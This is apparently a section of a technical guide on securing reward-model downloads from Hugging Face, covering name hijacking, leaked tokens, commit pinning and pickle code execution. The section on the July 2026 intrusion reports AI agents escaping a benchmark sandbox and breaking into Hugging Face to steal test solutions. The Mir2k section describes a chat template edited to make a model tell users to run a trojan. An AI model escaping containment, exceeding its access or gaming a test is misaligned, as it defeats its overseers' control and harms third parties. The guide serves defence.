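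Attackers already pass off malicious chat models as compressed copies. All five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were in GGUF, the usual format for models that people run on their own computers, and five of the six `anthfu` repositories had "gguf" in their names. A GGUF file also includes the chat template, so whoever makes the copy controls the template too. These numbers are tiny for a hub of this size, and most compressed copies are presumably harmless, but a team with enough memory for the original has little reason to take the extra risk of using a copy.

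### Finding Lab A's repository

If the second team finds the name `lab-a/rm-8b` in a tutorial, it should follow the link in the paper in which Lab A announced the model, or on Lab A's website. Search results, trending lists and AI assistants are useful for learning that a model exists but are not good sources for its address. If the paper has no link, the team can write to its authors.

Next, the team copies the full name from the linked page into its training script and has the computer compare it with the name from the tutorial. A program treats `Iab-a/rm-8b` and `lab-a/rm-8b` as different strings, however similar they look on screen. The script can also check every download against a short list of approved names, which protects colleagues who edit the script later.

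The second half of the name needs the same care. Amazon trained with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and Skywork also publishes Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2. An attacker could combine parts of these into a name ending in "V2-Qwen3-8B-v0.2", which would look like an ordinary update. A team that confuses two genuine reward models also trains on the wrong scores, even without an attacker.

The team should then open the account's page in a browser. Hugging Face gives some organisations a verification badge, but Protect AI points out that people easily overlook a missing badge and that code which downloads a model can't show whether the account is verified. Someone therefore has to check the page before putting the name in the script. The team should also check the account's age. If the paper is a year old and the account opened last week, the team should ask Lab A before going further. The fake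 Llama model of 24 November came from a new account, and ThreatRoundup reports that the same account returned five hours later under a new name with a second fake. An attacker can wait for an account to age, so this check mostly catches those who act quickly.

A link from the paper is better evidence that a repository is genuine than whether the account belongs to an organisation or a person. Skywork hosts its reward models itself, so a copy in a stranger's personal account is not the original. But a doctoral student who trained a reward model for a paper may well publish it under their own username, which makes that personal account the right one. A rule against personal accounts would reject the student's repository and accept one from a look-alike organisation such as `facebook-llama`.

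If several candidates remain, the team should use the repository that the developers link to, even if a copy is smaller, newer or more popular. A team that needs a compressed version can make one from the original. These steps identify the right name, but not who controls it today, since someone else can take over an abandoned name.

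## Checking who controls the account behind the name

The second team took the name `lab-a/rm-8b` from the paper in which Lab A announced its reward model. The name was right when the paper came out, but Lab A may since have closed or renamed its account, which can leave the old name free for a stranger to register. Or Lab A may still own the account while someone else holds a stolen token that can upload to it. The team's training script uses the same name in every case, so it doesn't show whether any of this has happened.

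### How a name becomes free

In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone can register the name of a deleted account. The new holder can then publish a model under the old path, and scripts that load the old model by name get the new one.

If Lab A deletes its account, requests for `lab-a/rm-8b` fail with a 404 ("not found") error, so the training script stops and someone looks into it. But Lab A might first transfer the model to another account, `lab-alpha`, and then delete `lab-a`. The hub then redirects requests to `lab-alpha/rm-8b` with code 307, and the script keeps working, so nobody has a reason to look at it. If a stranger later registers `lab-a` and uploads an `rm-8b`, the script downloads the stranger's model without an error, because a model that exists under the requested name takes priority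 over the redirect.

Renaming an account can have the same effect as deleting it. Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face AIJacking Attack* (2023) describes a test in which the company renamed an account from `high-rep-account` to `new-high-rep-account`. Requests for the old name redirected to the new one, but the old name was open for registration.

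| What happened to `lab-a` | The hub's answer to `lab-a/rm-8b` | What the team gets |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A deleted the account | 404 | an error |
| Lab A transferred the model, then deleted the account | 307 | the genuine model from its new address |
| Lab A renamed the account | a redirect | the genuine model from its new address |
| A stranger registered `lab-a` and uploaded an `rm-8b` | 200, an ordinary success | the stranger's model |

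The last response is the same as for a repository that has never moved, so a redirect is a useful warning only until someone exploits it.

Renaming a single model is less dangerous, because the old path stays inside Lab A's account and only people with upload rights there can reuse it, though they may do so by accident. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse an old name, because the redirects then stop working. Hugging Face intends the same behaviour. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url*, patrickramos complained that a reused name still led to the old address, and the reply attributed this to the browser's cache and mentioned a fix. If Lab A puts a different reward model under an old name, its users' scripts will switch to that model.

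### Takeovers on Google's and Microsoft's platforms

Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models to their customers. On Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, a green check mark shows that Google has verified that a model can be deployed. Several models with this mark belonged to accounts that no longer existed on Hugging Face. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, which had limited reach within Google's cloud. The attack also worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the endpoint serving the model and so a first foothold in the customer's environment. They removed the code from both models afterwards.

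Kaggle, Google's data-science site, also offered several models whose owners' account names were available to register. A team can therefore receive a hijacked model from a catalogue it trusts without using Hugging Face directly.

A search of GitHub found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names anyone could register. In one popular project, such a name was the default value of a setting, so a user who never chose a model would have downloaded whatever model was posted under that name. The search did not count victims. Unit 42 and Legit Security both staged the takeovers they describe, and neither reports one by a criminal.

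Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful" and blocks their deployment. This catches accounts that have been empty for a while, but it misses any name an attacker registers before the scan runs, because the owner then exists again.

### What Hugging Face has changed

In 2023 Hugging Face told Legit Security that it already had a mechanism to protect popular names. Legit Security still took over `sberbank-ai`, the former name of the account `ai-forever`, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Hugging Face manually added the name to its blocklist after the report. Legit Security also searched old copies of the site in the Internet Archive and found tens of other accounts with the same weakness. Because the archive is incomplete, it suspects there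 were many more.

The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* describes the policy as retiring the most popular names automatically and the rest manually. Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, doubted that manual retirement could keep up. The policy also suits reward models badly. A specialised reward model may have only a few hundred downloads, so a popularity threshold would probably leave its name unprotected, even though each download can feed a training run.

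Two years later, in September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that they had discussed the problem with Hugging Face and that the risk still existed. Hugging Face has since said little in public about old names. In *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on its forum, a user who is not on the staff collected the available documentation. Hugging Face promises redirects there when someone renames or transfers a single repository. For a whole organisation, the user found no statement on whether the old name stays reserved or how long redirects last. Hugging Face may have tightened its rules without announcing it, but teams should still assume that a stranger can register an abandoned name.

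### Checking every name in a project

The team begins by listing every model name its software can request. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching download commands, default values, comments and the explanatory text inside functions. The team also searches configuration files, notebooks and installed libraries, because a library may have its own default reward model. Some repositories also refer to others. For example, a reward model published as an adapter, a small set of changes to a larger model, usually gives the larger model's name in its configuration, and the loading library downloads that model too.

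Next, the team asks the hub where each name leads. A short script is enough:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

names = ["lab-a/rm-8b"]   # every name found in the search
for name in names:
    try:
        current = HfApi().model_info(name).id
    except Exception as error:
        print(name, "failed:", error)
        continue
    if current != name:
        print(name, "now leads to", current)
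```

The script fetches the model's current name and compares it with the one in the code. If the names differ, the hub has followed a redirect. A 404 error can mean that the owner's account is gone, but according to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, outsiders also get this error when an owner makes a repository private. The team should open the account's page to see whether it still exists. If it does, the team can ask whoever holds it about the missing model. If it doesn't, the team should immediately remove the name from its code, including unused scripts.

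Testing a model's name only in a browser can miss failures in other tools. In a 2022 case described in the forum thread, the old name of a Swedish library's model worked in the browser and in Git, but not in Transformers, the software many teams use to load models. Hugging Face fixed a related fault that August.

### The check after `lab-a` becomes `lab-alpha`

Suppose Lab A joins a larger institute and renames its account `lab-alpha`. The second team searches its code and finds `lab-a/rm-8b` in the training script, an evaluation tool's default value, a notebook and a comment with a sample command. The script above prints that `lab-a/rm-8b` now redirects to `lab-alpha/rm-8b`. The team opens the `lab-a` page and finds no account there.

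The redirect is good evidence that `lab-alpha` is genuine, because only someone with extensive rights in the old account could have set it up. For example, moving a model out of an organisation requires administrator rights. A thief could have had those rights, so the team also checks that Lab A's website links to the new account. The team then replaces the old name in all four places, including the comment, which a colleague might copy.

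The next run will download all 16 GB again, because the local cache has no folder for `lab-alpha/rm-8b`. The team can then compare the commit hashes in `refs/main` in the old and new cache folders. A rename doesn't alter a repository's history, so the hashes should match if Lab A has made no changes since the last download.

Suppose a stranger registered `lab-a` before the team ran its check. The script prints nothing, because the requested name now leads to a model with that same name. The risk of this depends on how often the team checks. If it checks every 30 days and the stranger acts six days after the rename, the chance that a check falls within those six days is 6/30, or 20%. Running the script before every training run makes the team more likely to catch the redirect, but a team that trains rarely can still miss it.

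After a takeover, the team has to look for other signs. The account may be much younger than the paper, Lab A's other models may be missing, or the commit hash from an earlier download may no longer appear in the history. Pinning a commit hash would make the download fail, because the stranger's repository doesn't contain that commit. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face also recommends pinning.

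### When the owner hasn't changed

An attacker with a valid access token doesn't need an abandoned name, because the token lets a program act for a user without a password. Developers sometimes leave these tokens in code they publish. In *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) describes searching GitHub and Hugging Face for them in November 2023 on behalf of the company Lasso Security. He found 1,681 that still worked, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft.

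The tokens included 655 that allowed their holders to change files, 77 of them in organisations' accounts. These organisations included EleutherAI and BigScience, the group that developed the language model Bloom. Lanyado demonstrated the access by creating an empty repository named `test` in `meta-llama`. A criminal with the same token could have replaced the weights of a Llama model, and the model would still have passed every check of its name and account.

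Lanyado informed the owners, and many of them, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day. Hugging Face also stopped an old type of organisation token, which it had already officially retired, from reading private models. By August 2024 it was scanning every repository and commit for tokens and passwords and emailing the owner when it found one that worked, according to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (2024). These scans cover its own repositories, so they can miss a token on GitHub. TechTarget reports that after a separate breach exposed secrets in Spaces, its service for hosting small applications, Hugging Face revoked tokens, removed organisation tokens altogether and expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens.

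Leaks continued, and Tenable (2025) found a token with extensive rights in the public code of LLaVA-NeXT, a project for models that process images and text. The token put three organisations on Hugging Face at risk: `llms-lab`, `LongVa` and `Evo-LMM`. Tenable first asked for a security contact on 14 April 2025 and asked again on 2 May. No official fix was available, so it advised users to treat everything from the three organisations as untrusted. Checking that the accounts belonged to their rightful owners would not have revealed this risk.

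### The conversion service

Owners can also accept an attacker's files into their own repositories. Hugging Face ran a service that converted weights from pickle to the safer safetensors format, and anyone could request a conversion for any public repository. A bot called `SFconvertbot` then proposed the new file to the owner as a pull request, a suggested change that takes effect once the owner accepts it.

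To convert a pickle file, the service had to load it, so any code in the file ran on the service's machine. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, showed that a prepared model could run code there and contact an outside server. The researchers didn't take the bot's token, but an attacker could have stolen it and sent pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the hub. In a replica of the service, the researchers also found that their changes remained in place for later users, so an attacker could have altered every model people submitted afterwards.

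The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, and model owners trusted it. The most prominent Google example was an image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. Google had accepted the bot's pull request for that model but rejected one from someone else that only changed the description. Among the ten most downloaded models from each of Google and Microsoft, HiddenLayer counted 16.3 million monthly downloads for those whose owners had accepted the bot's changes. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model and did not establish whether anyone had used the flaw before. It warned Hugging Face before publication so that the company could close the service or add safeguards, but its report mentions no fix.

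A reward model would have been a convenient target because owners expect a conversion to replace the whole weight file, and they can't tell by reading the new file whether the model's scores have changed. But they can compare the weights with a program. Changing the format shouldn't change any weight, so Lab A could convert its own copy on an isolated machine and reject the pull request if any weight differed.

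### The intrusion of July 2026

The autonomous agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had disabled some safeguards for the test. The agents escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in a package server. Hugging Face believes they then attacked its systems to steal the benchmark's solutions.

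Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs an attack on Hugging Face by AI agents. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. One flaw let them read secrets from a production machine, and another let them run code on it. From there they moved into the internal network and the source control for Hugging Face's own software.

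According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the published accounts, the agents accessed an internal database, service credentials and a small number of source-code repositories, and obtained write permissions. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys, but one object the agents read contained 136 keys. The company found no unauthorised change to its code, container images or packages that had reached users.

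Hugging Face identified access to five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, the company said it had "verified clean" its container images and published packages, but for public models it said it had "found no evidence of tampering". In the later summary, it stated more firmly that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

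That finding rests on the actions that Hugging Face could recover, mainly from the agents' logs on an outside machine they had used as a base. Hugging Face matched these actions with its own records and deciphered most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted commands. The reconstruction would miss a change that left no trace in either set of records, but the agents' behaviour makes such a change unlikely. They were looking for test answers, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the analysis as saying that the agents made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the action.

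So there is little reason to think these agents altered a reward model. But the investigation covered only one intrusion over a few days. It did not cover whether someone with a stolen token had changed `lab-a/rm-8b` in the spring, or whether the hub had other intruders. A team that kept a copy from before 9 July can compare it with the current files instead of relying on Hugging Face's logs.

The incident also makes leaked credentials more worrying. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used credentials that other parties had exposed publicly, and they entered four accounts on four outside services. Lanyado's project to find leaked tokens took a month, but agents that take thousands of actions in a few days could search much faster. Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and publishers of reward models have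 particular reason to do so.

### What publishers and hubs can do

If Lab A wants a new name, it is safer to open `lab-alpha`, transfer the models there and keep `lab-a` as an empty account. The redirects keep working, and nobody else can register the old name. The empty account needs the same protection as the new one, since anyone who controls it can create a new `rm-8b` there. If Lab A has already renamed the account, it can try to register the old name itself. This may end the redirect and make old scripts fail, which is much better than having them load a stranger's reward model.

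Lab A should protect logins by requiring a second factor, such as a code from a phone, from everyone who can change files. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes a setting that enforces this for all members of an organisation, though only on paid plans. According to its *Changelog*, Hugging Face has also introduced passkeys, which replace the password with a fingerprint, a face scan or a security key. None of this stops someone who has stolen a token, because programs use tokens instead of logging in.

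Lab A should therefore limit what each token can do. Hugging Face offers fine-grained tokens, which can be limited to a single repository. A program that only downloads `rm-8b` needs a token that can only read that repository. If the token leaks, the thief can't use it to change the model's scores. Lab A can also assign each member a role, so that a student who only runs evaluations can't upload.

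Lab A may not need a stored token for automatic uploads. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) explains that build systems such as GitHub's have been able to prove their identity to Hugging Face directly since June 2026. With this method, there is no long-lived token for someone to leave in public code. An attacker who takes over the build system can still publish, so Lab A has to protect the build system too.

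Hubs could prevent the reuse of account names by never releasing them. Legit Security recommended a retirement mechanism like GitHub's, and the `sberbank-ai` case suggests that retirement should not depend on popularity. A hub that wants to recycle account names could instead block only the full paths that once held a model. A new owner of `lab-a` could then publish anything except a model named `rm-8b`, and scripts that still request the old reward model would get either the genuine one or an error.

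## Fixing the exact version with a commit hash

Lab A can add a commit to `main` at any time, so a script that loads `lab-a/rm-8b` from `main` can get different files tomorrow, even if Lab A keeps its account and tokens secure. The team running the script can prevent this by pinning, which means requesting one fixed commit hash.

Most updates are legitimate, as when publishers correct model cards, repair chat templates or convert weights to other formats. But even a legitimate update can spoil an experiment. Suppose Lab A retrains its reward model and the new version scores every answer five points higher. A team that uses the model to keep only answers scoring above 3 will now also keep those that used to score −1.

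An update can put two versions of a reward model into one training run. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that each process in distributed training loads its own copy of a model. If one machine can't reach the hub when the job starts and loads an older cached version, it could score its share of a GRPO group five points lower than the other machines.

A hostile update from anyone with upload rights reaches the team in exactly the same way.

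### The Mir2k models

In November 2026 an attacker with a new Hugging Face account, `Mir2k`, published harmless-looking models and made them malicious a few days later. They were chat models in the GGUF format, not reward models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the attacker created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected soon.

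The attacker uploaded the other two models on 22 and 24 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Each file had a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part that programs for running models never read. The chat templates were clean, so nothing prompted anyone to start the trojan.

On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every reply with a command that, if the user pasted it into PowerShell, would extract and run the trojan. According to ThreatRoundup, the attacker changed the templates twice that day. The first command looked for the model file at one fixed path in the Downloads folder, and the second searched the whole user profile. By the next day the two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, including any from before the switch. Hugging Face had disabled both repositories by 29 November.

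A user who had pinned the 24 November version would have kept the clean template, so the model would never have printed the command. The user would still have had the trojan, which was in the file from the start.

Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined a hidden program with a template armed days later. The hidden program wouldn't work in Lab A's safetensors files, because the loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end. The delayed change to the template would still work. An attacker could publish a sound reward model, wait until papers and tutorials recommend it, and then edit the template or the last layer. Anyone who examined the model before the edit would have found nothing wrong.

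### What a commit hash covers

Hugging Face keeps model repositories in Git, a system for recording versions of files. Git computes a SHA-1 hash for each small file, such as `config.json`. For a large file, Git stores and hashes only a short text pointer containing the file's size and SHA-256 hash, and the hub keeps the file itself elsewhere. Git then hashes the list of file names and their hashes. The commit records the hash of that list, the previous commit's hash, the author, the date and a message. The commit hash is the SHA-1 hash of this record, written as 40 hexadecimal digits.

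```
commit hash (SHA-1)
└─ list of files (SHA-1)
   ├─ tokenizer_config.json (SHA-1 of the file)
   └─ model-00004-of-00004.safetensors (SHA-1 of the pointer)
      └─ about 4 GB of weights (SHA-256)
```

Suppose someone edits the fourth file of Lab A's reward model to reverse the sign of the last layer's weights. The file's SHA-256 hash changes, and so does the pointer, which contains that hash. This changes the pointer's own hash and then the hash of the file list, which gives the altered model a new commit hash. The old commit hash still identifies the original model.

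A branch or tag is a name that points to a commit. `main` moves with every upload, and someone with write access can delete even a version tag such as `v1.0` and recreate it on another commit. According to Hugging Face, the local cache therefore updates its stored hash for a tag just as it does for `main`. The team should use all 40 digits of the commit hash, because the library has to query the hub to resolve a shortened one.

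Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, from a version before 1.0, shows that the download function doesn't recompute this chain of hashes. The function reads the commit hash from the hub's reply, and if it differs from the one requested, the function treats the request as one for a branch or tag and continues. Pinning a commit therefore relies on the hub to return the right files, unless the team also checks the downloaded bytes.

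### Pinning the model, the tokenizer and the code

In Transformers, the commit hash goes into the argument `revision`, according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*. With an invented commit hash, the team's code looks like this:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification, AutoTokenizer

PIN = "5d0c3f7a91be4826c7f0a2d4e8b16395fa7c0e12"

model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
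    "lab-a/rm-8b", revision=PIN, num_labels=1)
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("lab-a/rm-8b", revision=PIN)
```

The tokenizer needs the argument too, or someone could still change the scores by editing the chat template.

Even without an attacker, a request for `main` can mix files from two versions. *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a Hugging Face forum thread, explains that `snapshot_download` first looks up the exact commit and then fetches every file from it. Downloads of single files can use the branch name instead. Unless the team specifies a full commit hash, it could get the old configuration with the new weights if Lab A uploads a new version between two such downloads.

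Remote code may need its own pinned version. Hugging Face recommends fixing the revision of any model with remote code, because the code may change. If the Python files are in the model's own repository, `revision` pins them too. But `config.json` can also point to code in another repository, and a separate argument, `code_revision`, pins that code. Without it, the library runs the newest code from the second repository, even if the weights are pinned.

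Remote code can also download other models. One reward model on Hugging Face has a Python file that can load a base model by the name given in the configuration. It fetches the newest version of the base model unless the settings for that download include a revision. A team that allows remote code therefore has to search the code for further downloads and pin those as well.

### Pinning in training frameworks

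Training frameworks often load the reward model for the team, so the team has to find out where to put the commit hash. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, TRL uses the same extra loading arguments, `model_init_kwargs`, for the policy and the reward model when the team gives both by name. If the team adds Lab A's commit hash there, TRL will also request that commit from the policy's repository, where it doesn't exist, and the run will stop with an error.

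TRL also accepts a reward model that the team has already loaded, so the code above solves the problem. The team passes `model` as the reward function and `tokenizer` as `reward_processing_classes`. It shouldn't leave that setting empty, because TRL then fetches a tokenizer automatically.

verl, another open-source training library, has a separate setting for the reward model's location. Ding, in *Reward Loop*, calls it `reward.reward_model.model_path` and names Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as an example of a model to use. The sample reward-model settings in verl's *Config Explanation* include a path and a switch for remote code, but no revision.

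OpenRLHF also separates the reward model from the policy. An older readme, copied by Ecosyste.ms, describes a `--reward_pretrain` option for naming one or more reward models, but it is unclear whether any version accepts a commit hash for them. The readme also describes an option for getting scores from a reward model on another server. In that case, the team could pin the model in the server's code.

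A simpler method avoids these differences. The team downloads the pinned version first and gives the framework the folder instead of the name:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

folder = snapshot_download("lab-a/rm-8b", revision=PIN)
```

TRL accepts a local folder in place of a model name, and verl's sample settings use one for the reward model. OpenRLHF probably accepts one too, since the standard loading functions do. The framework then loads the weights, configuration and tokenizer from that folder and does not need to check the hub for a newer version.

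None of the works above measures how many projects pin their models or how often published models change. Saraf and Balassiano counted projects that used names a stranger could register, but not how many of these also pinned a version. The conversion bot's tens of thousands of proposals suggest that changes after publication are common, although owners didn't accept all of them. Pinning is probably rare among beginners, because the default is `main` and sample code often gives only the model's name.

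### Three changes to `lab-a/rm-8b`

If the second team has pinned a good commit, what it gets after a later change depends on what happened on the hub and whether the files are already in the local cache. If they are, the library returns them without contacting the hub.

| What happened | Request for `main` | Pinned request, empty cache | Pinned request, files in the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone added a commit to `main` | the new files | the old files | the old files |
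| A stranger registered `lab-a` and uploaded an `rm-8b` | the stranger's files | an error | the old files |
| Someone deleted the old history | the current files | an error | the old files |

After an update to `main`, the pinned request still returns the old files, whether Lab A or a thief with a stolen token made the update. The thief can add a commit but can't put different files under the old hash. Pinning helps most in this case because any check of the name and the account would succeed.

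If a stranger re-registers Lab A's account name, the stranger's repository normally lacks the pinned commit, so the download fails with an error. The main danger is that someone in a hurry removes the pin to clear the error and downloads the stranger's model. The team should treat the error as a possible takeover and ask Lab A about it.

A stranger with a full copy of Lab A's repository could upload the old history and add a malicious commit on top. The pinned request would then return Lab A's genuine files, so the team would be safe but might not notice the takeover.

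The stranger could also try to misdirect the request by naming a branch after the old commit's 40-digit hash. Git treats such a string as a commit, and GitHub forbids such branch names. It is unclear how Hugging Face would handle one, so the team should check which commit the hub reports, as shown below.

Lab A might merge its repository's whole commit history into a single commit to save space, which the hub's client library has a function for. An attacker might do the same to hide earlier changes. In both cases the old commit hash stops working on new machines, perhaps after a delay. An honest cleanup doesn't change the SHA-256 hashes of the weight files, so the team can compare them with the hashes of its own copy and pin the new commit if every file matches. A team without a copy can't make this comparison and may have lost the version it trained with.

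If the files are already in a machine's cache, the pinned request works in all three cases. But the library accepts a cached file based on its location, so someone who can write to a shared cache can change the weights without affecting the pin.

### What a pin can miss

Pinning a checkpoint to a commit hash fixes its version but doesn't show that the version is free of tampering. If an attacker altered `rm-8b` on Monday and the team pinned it on Tuesday, the team will keep getting the altered model for as long as it uses that pin. With the pin, the team can at least see which version each policy was trained on, which makes it much easier to find the affected policies later.

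A commit hash may also point to a stranger's changes, because anyone can open a pull request on a public model. Users can download the proposed files under the model's usual name by giving a revision such as `refs/pr/1`. The hub probably also accepts a pull request's commit hash, since it keeps pull requests in the same repository, but its cache documentation doesn't confirm this. If the hub accepts such hashes, an attacker could open a pull request with altered weights and write a tutorial that recommends `lab-a/rm-8b` with that commit hash. The model name and account would be correct, and pinning a version would make the tutorial seem careful, but users' scores would come from the attacker's weights.

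The team should therefore take the commit hash from the history of `main`, or check it against that history:

```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

api = HfApi()
assert api.model_info("lab-a/rm-8b", revision=PIN).sha == PIN
assert PIN in [c.commit_id for c in api.list_repo_commits("lab-a/rm-8b")]
```

The second-to-last line stops the script if the hub resolves the request to a different commit, for example because of a misleading branch name. The last line stops it if the commit isn't in the history of `main`. This check can also stop the script after a legitimate cleanup of the history, and the team then has to compare the files.

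SHA-1 is a smaller worry. In 2017 researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Their method requires the attacker to create both files, so an outsider can't use it to replace a file that Lab A wrote. A contributor could prepare a harmless Python file and a harmful one with the same hash, get Lab A to accept the harmless one, and swap them later, but they would also need a way to make the hub deliver the harmful file. Git has since added a check for files made this way. SHA-256 also protects the weights, while templates, configurations and code are usually small enough that Git covers them only with SHA-1.

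Missed fixes are a more likely problem. If Lab A discovers that its template leaves out a closing marker, it will correct `main`, but the second team, still using the old commit, will keep training on noisy scores. A team that no longer looks at `main` will also miss any warning Lab A posts in its model card about a compromised version. The team should therefore check the repository regularly, for instance before each training run.

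### Reviewing an update before moving the pin

When Lab A adds a commit, the team first lists the files that changed. A script can do this without downloading any weights, because the hub provides a hash for each file:

```python
def files(commit):
    info = api.model_info("lab-a/rm-8b", revision=commit, files_metadata=True)
    return {f.rfilename: f.blob_id for f in info.siblings}

old, new = files(PIN), files(NEW_COMMIT)
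for name in sorted(old.keys() | new.keys()):
    if old.get(name) != new.get(name):
        print(name)
```

Next, the team compares the list with Lab A's explanation. If the commit message mentions a typo in the model card and the script prints `model-00004-of-00004.safetensors`, the team should keep the old pin and contact Lab A through its website, not through the repository's discussion page, which a thief with Lab A's token may control. What to do with the changed files depends on their type:

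| Changed file | What the team does |
|---|---|
| `README.md` | reads it for reasons, warnings and new instructions |
| Chat template or tokenizer files | compares the two versions line by line and runs the same conversations through both |
| `config.json` | looks for new links to code and for changes to score settings such as `mean` and `std` |
| Python files | reads them before running anything |
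| Weights | treats the update as a new reward model and tests its scores |

A large tokenizer file is too long to read, so the team can use a program to list the entries that differ between versions. Correcting one special token should change only a few lines. If thousands of ordinary words have new IDs, the old weights no longer match the vocabulary.

The team can also wait before adopting non-urgent updates. Hugging Face disabled the Mir2k models within three days of the switch, so waiting a week would have avoided the armed templates. Waiting gives less protection against altered scores, because other users may take months to notice them.

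If the update passes, a second person approves the new commit hash, and the team changes it in the model and tokenizer calls together. KIberblick recommends recording the file's SHA-256 hash with the commit and giving everyone on the team exactly that file, ideally from an internal store. The team should switch to the new version only between training runs and keep the old files so that it can return to them even if Lab A deletes its history.

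## Loading the files without running an attacker's code

After pinning a commit of `lab-a/rm-8b`, the second team still has to load the model into memory. Loading can run the publisher's code, depending mainly on how Lab A saved the weights and whether the model needs Python files from the repository.

### How a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Python carries them out one by one and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where later instructions can use them. Attackers rely on the REDUCE instruction, which takes a function and its arguments from the stack and calls the function (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*).

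An honest weight file needs such calls too. To restore one layer of a reward model, the instructions do roughly this:

1. Look up PyTorch's function for rebuilding a block of numbers.
2. Put the function on the stack, along with the position and shape of the block.
3. Call the function.
4. Store the result under the layer's name.

An attacker can add another call that looks up a function for running shell commands and passes it a command. Ordinary pickle loading executes both calls in the same way. The remaining instructions can still rebuild the real reward model, so the user gets a working model and no error message.

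A file's name may not reveal its format. According to Zhao and colleagues, PyTorch files ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth` are usually ZIP archives with a pickle file inside.

Casey and colleagues tested the attack on copies of real Hugging Face models by adding a harmless instruction that wrote a small text file, then loading the result. The attack worked for 8,190 of 8,604 pickle-based files (95%), and most failures came from missing libraries. The paper's overall figure of 96% also covers formats such as ONNX, where the attack works only if the victim separately executes text from the file's metadata.

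### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header is a text in JSON format with the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. For a final layer with 4,096 weights of two bytes each, the entry could look like this:

```json
"score.weight": {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [1, 4096], "data_offsets": [0, 8192]}
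```

The loader copies those 8,192 bytes into memory as a row of 4,096 numbers. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need a bug in the loader to run code.

Casey and colleagues point out that safetensors can't store a network's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run, which is one reason developers still use pickle. This matters little for a finished reward model, because the loading library already contains the code for common architectures. If the library lacks the code for an architecture, it has to come from elsewhere, often the model's repository.

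### PyTorch's restricted loading

Some older checkpoints exist only as pickle files. PyTorch can load these in a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which permits only a short list of functions, mainly those for rebuilding blocks of numbers and simple containers. If the file calls for anything else, such as a shell command, loading stops with an error. This mode has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

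In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed a security flaw in the restricted mode, publicly recorded as CVE-2025-32434. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially built file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. Teams that had followed the usual advice to turn on this option were exposed until they upgraded to version 2.6.0, which fixed the flaw.

The mode also protects only the calls that use it. Tenable's *CVE-2026-1839* describes a part of Transformers that didn't use the mode when it restored the random-number generator's state. On PyTorch versions below 2.6, a malicious checkpoint could run code when someone resumed a training run. Transformers 5.0.0rc3 fixed the flaw. A team that only scores answers with `rm-8b` doesn't load the file with that state, but a team that continues Lab A's training from a downloaded checkpoint may.

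### How common pickle files and attacks are

Zhao and colleagues found that over 55% of the model files they counted on Hugging Face in July 2024 used pickle-based formats. Of their 91 malicious models, 76 used pickle and 15 used Keras, a library whose model files can include small Python functions. Some of the 91 were harmless experiments by security researchers.

Casey and colleagues examined the 4,023 most downloaded repositories as of March 2024, which contained 22,834 model files. They classified 59% of the files as unsafe, but this includes ONNX and NumPy files, which Zhao and colleagues consider safe from code injection. Pickle-based files alone made up 38%. The two teams' shares aren't directly comparable, because Zhao and colleagues covered nearly the whole hub, while Casey and colleagues covered only its most popular models, which may have moved to safetensors sooner.

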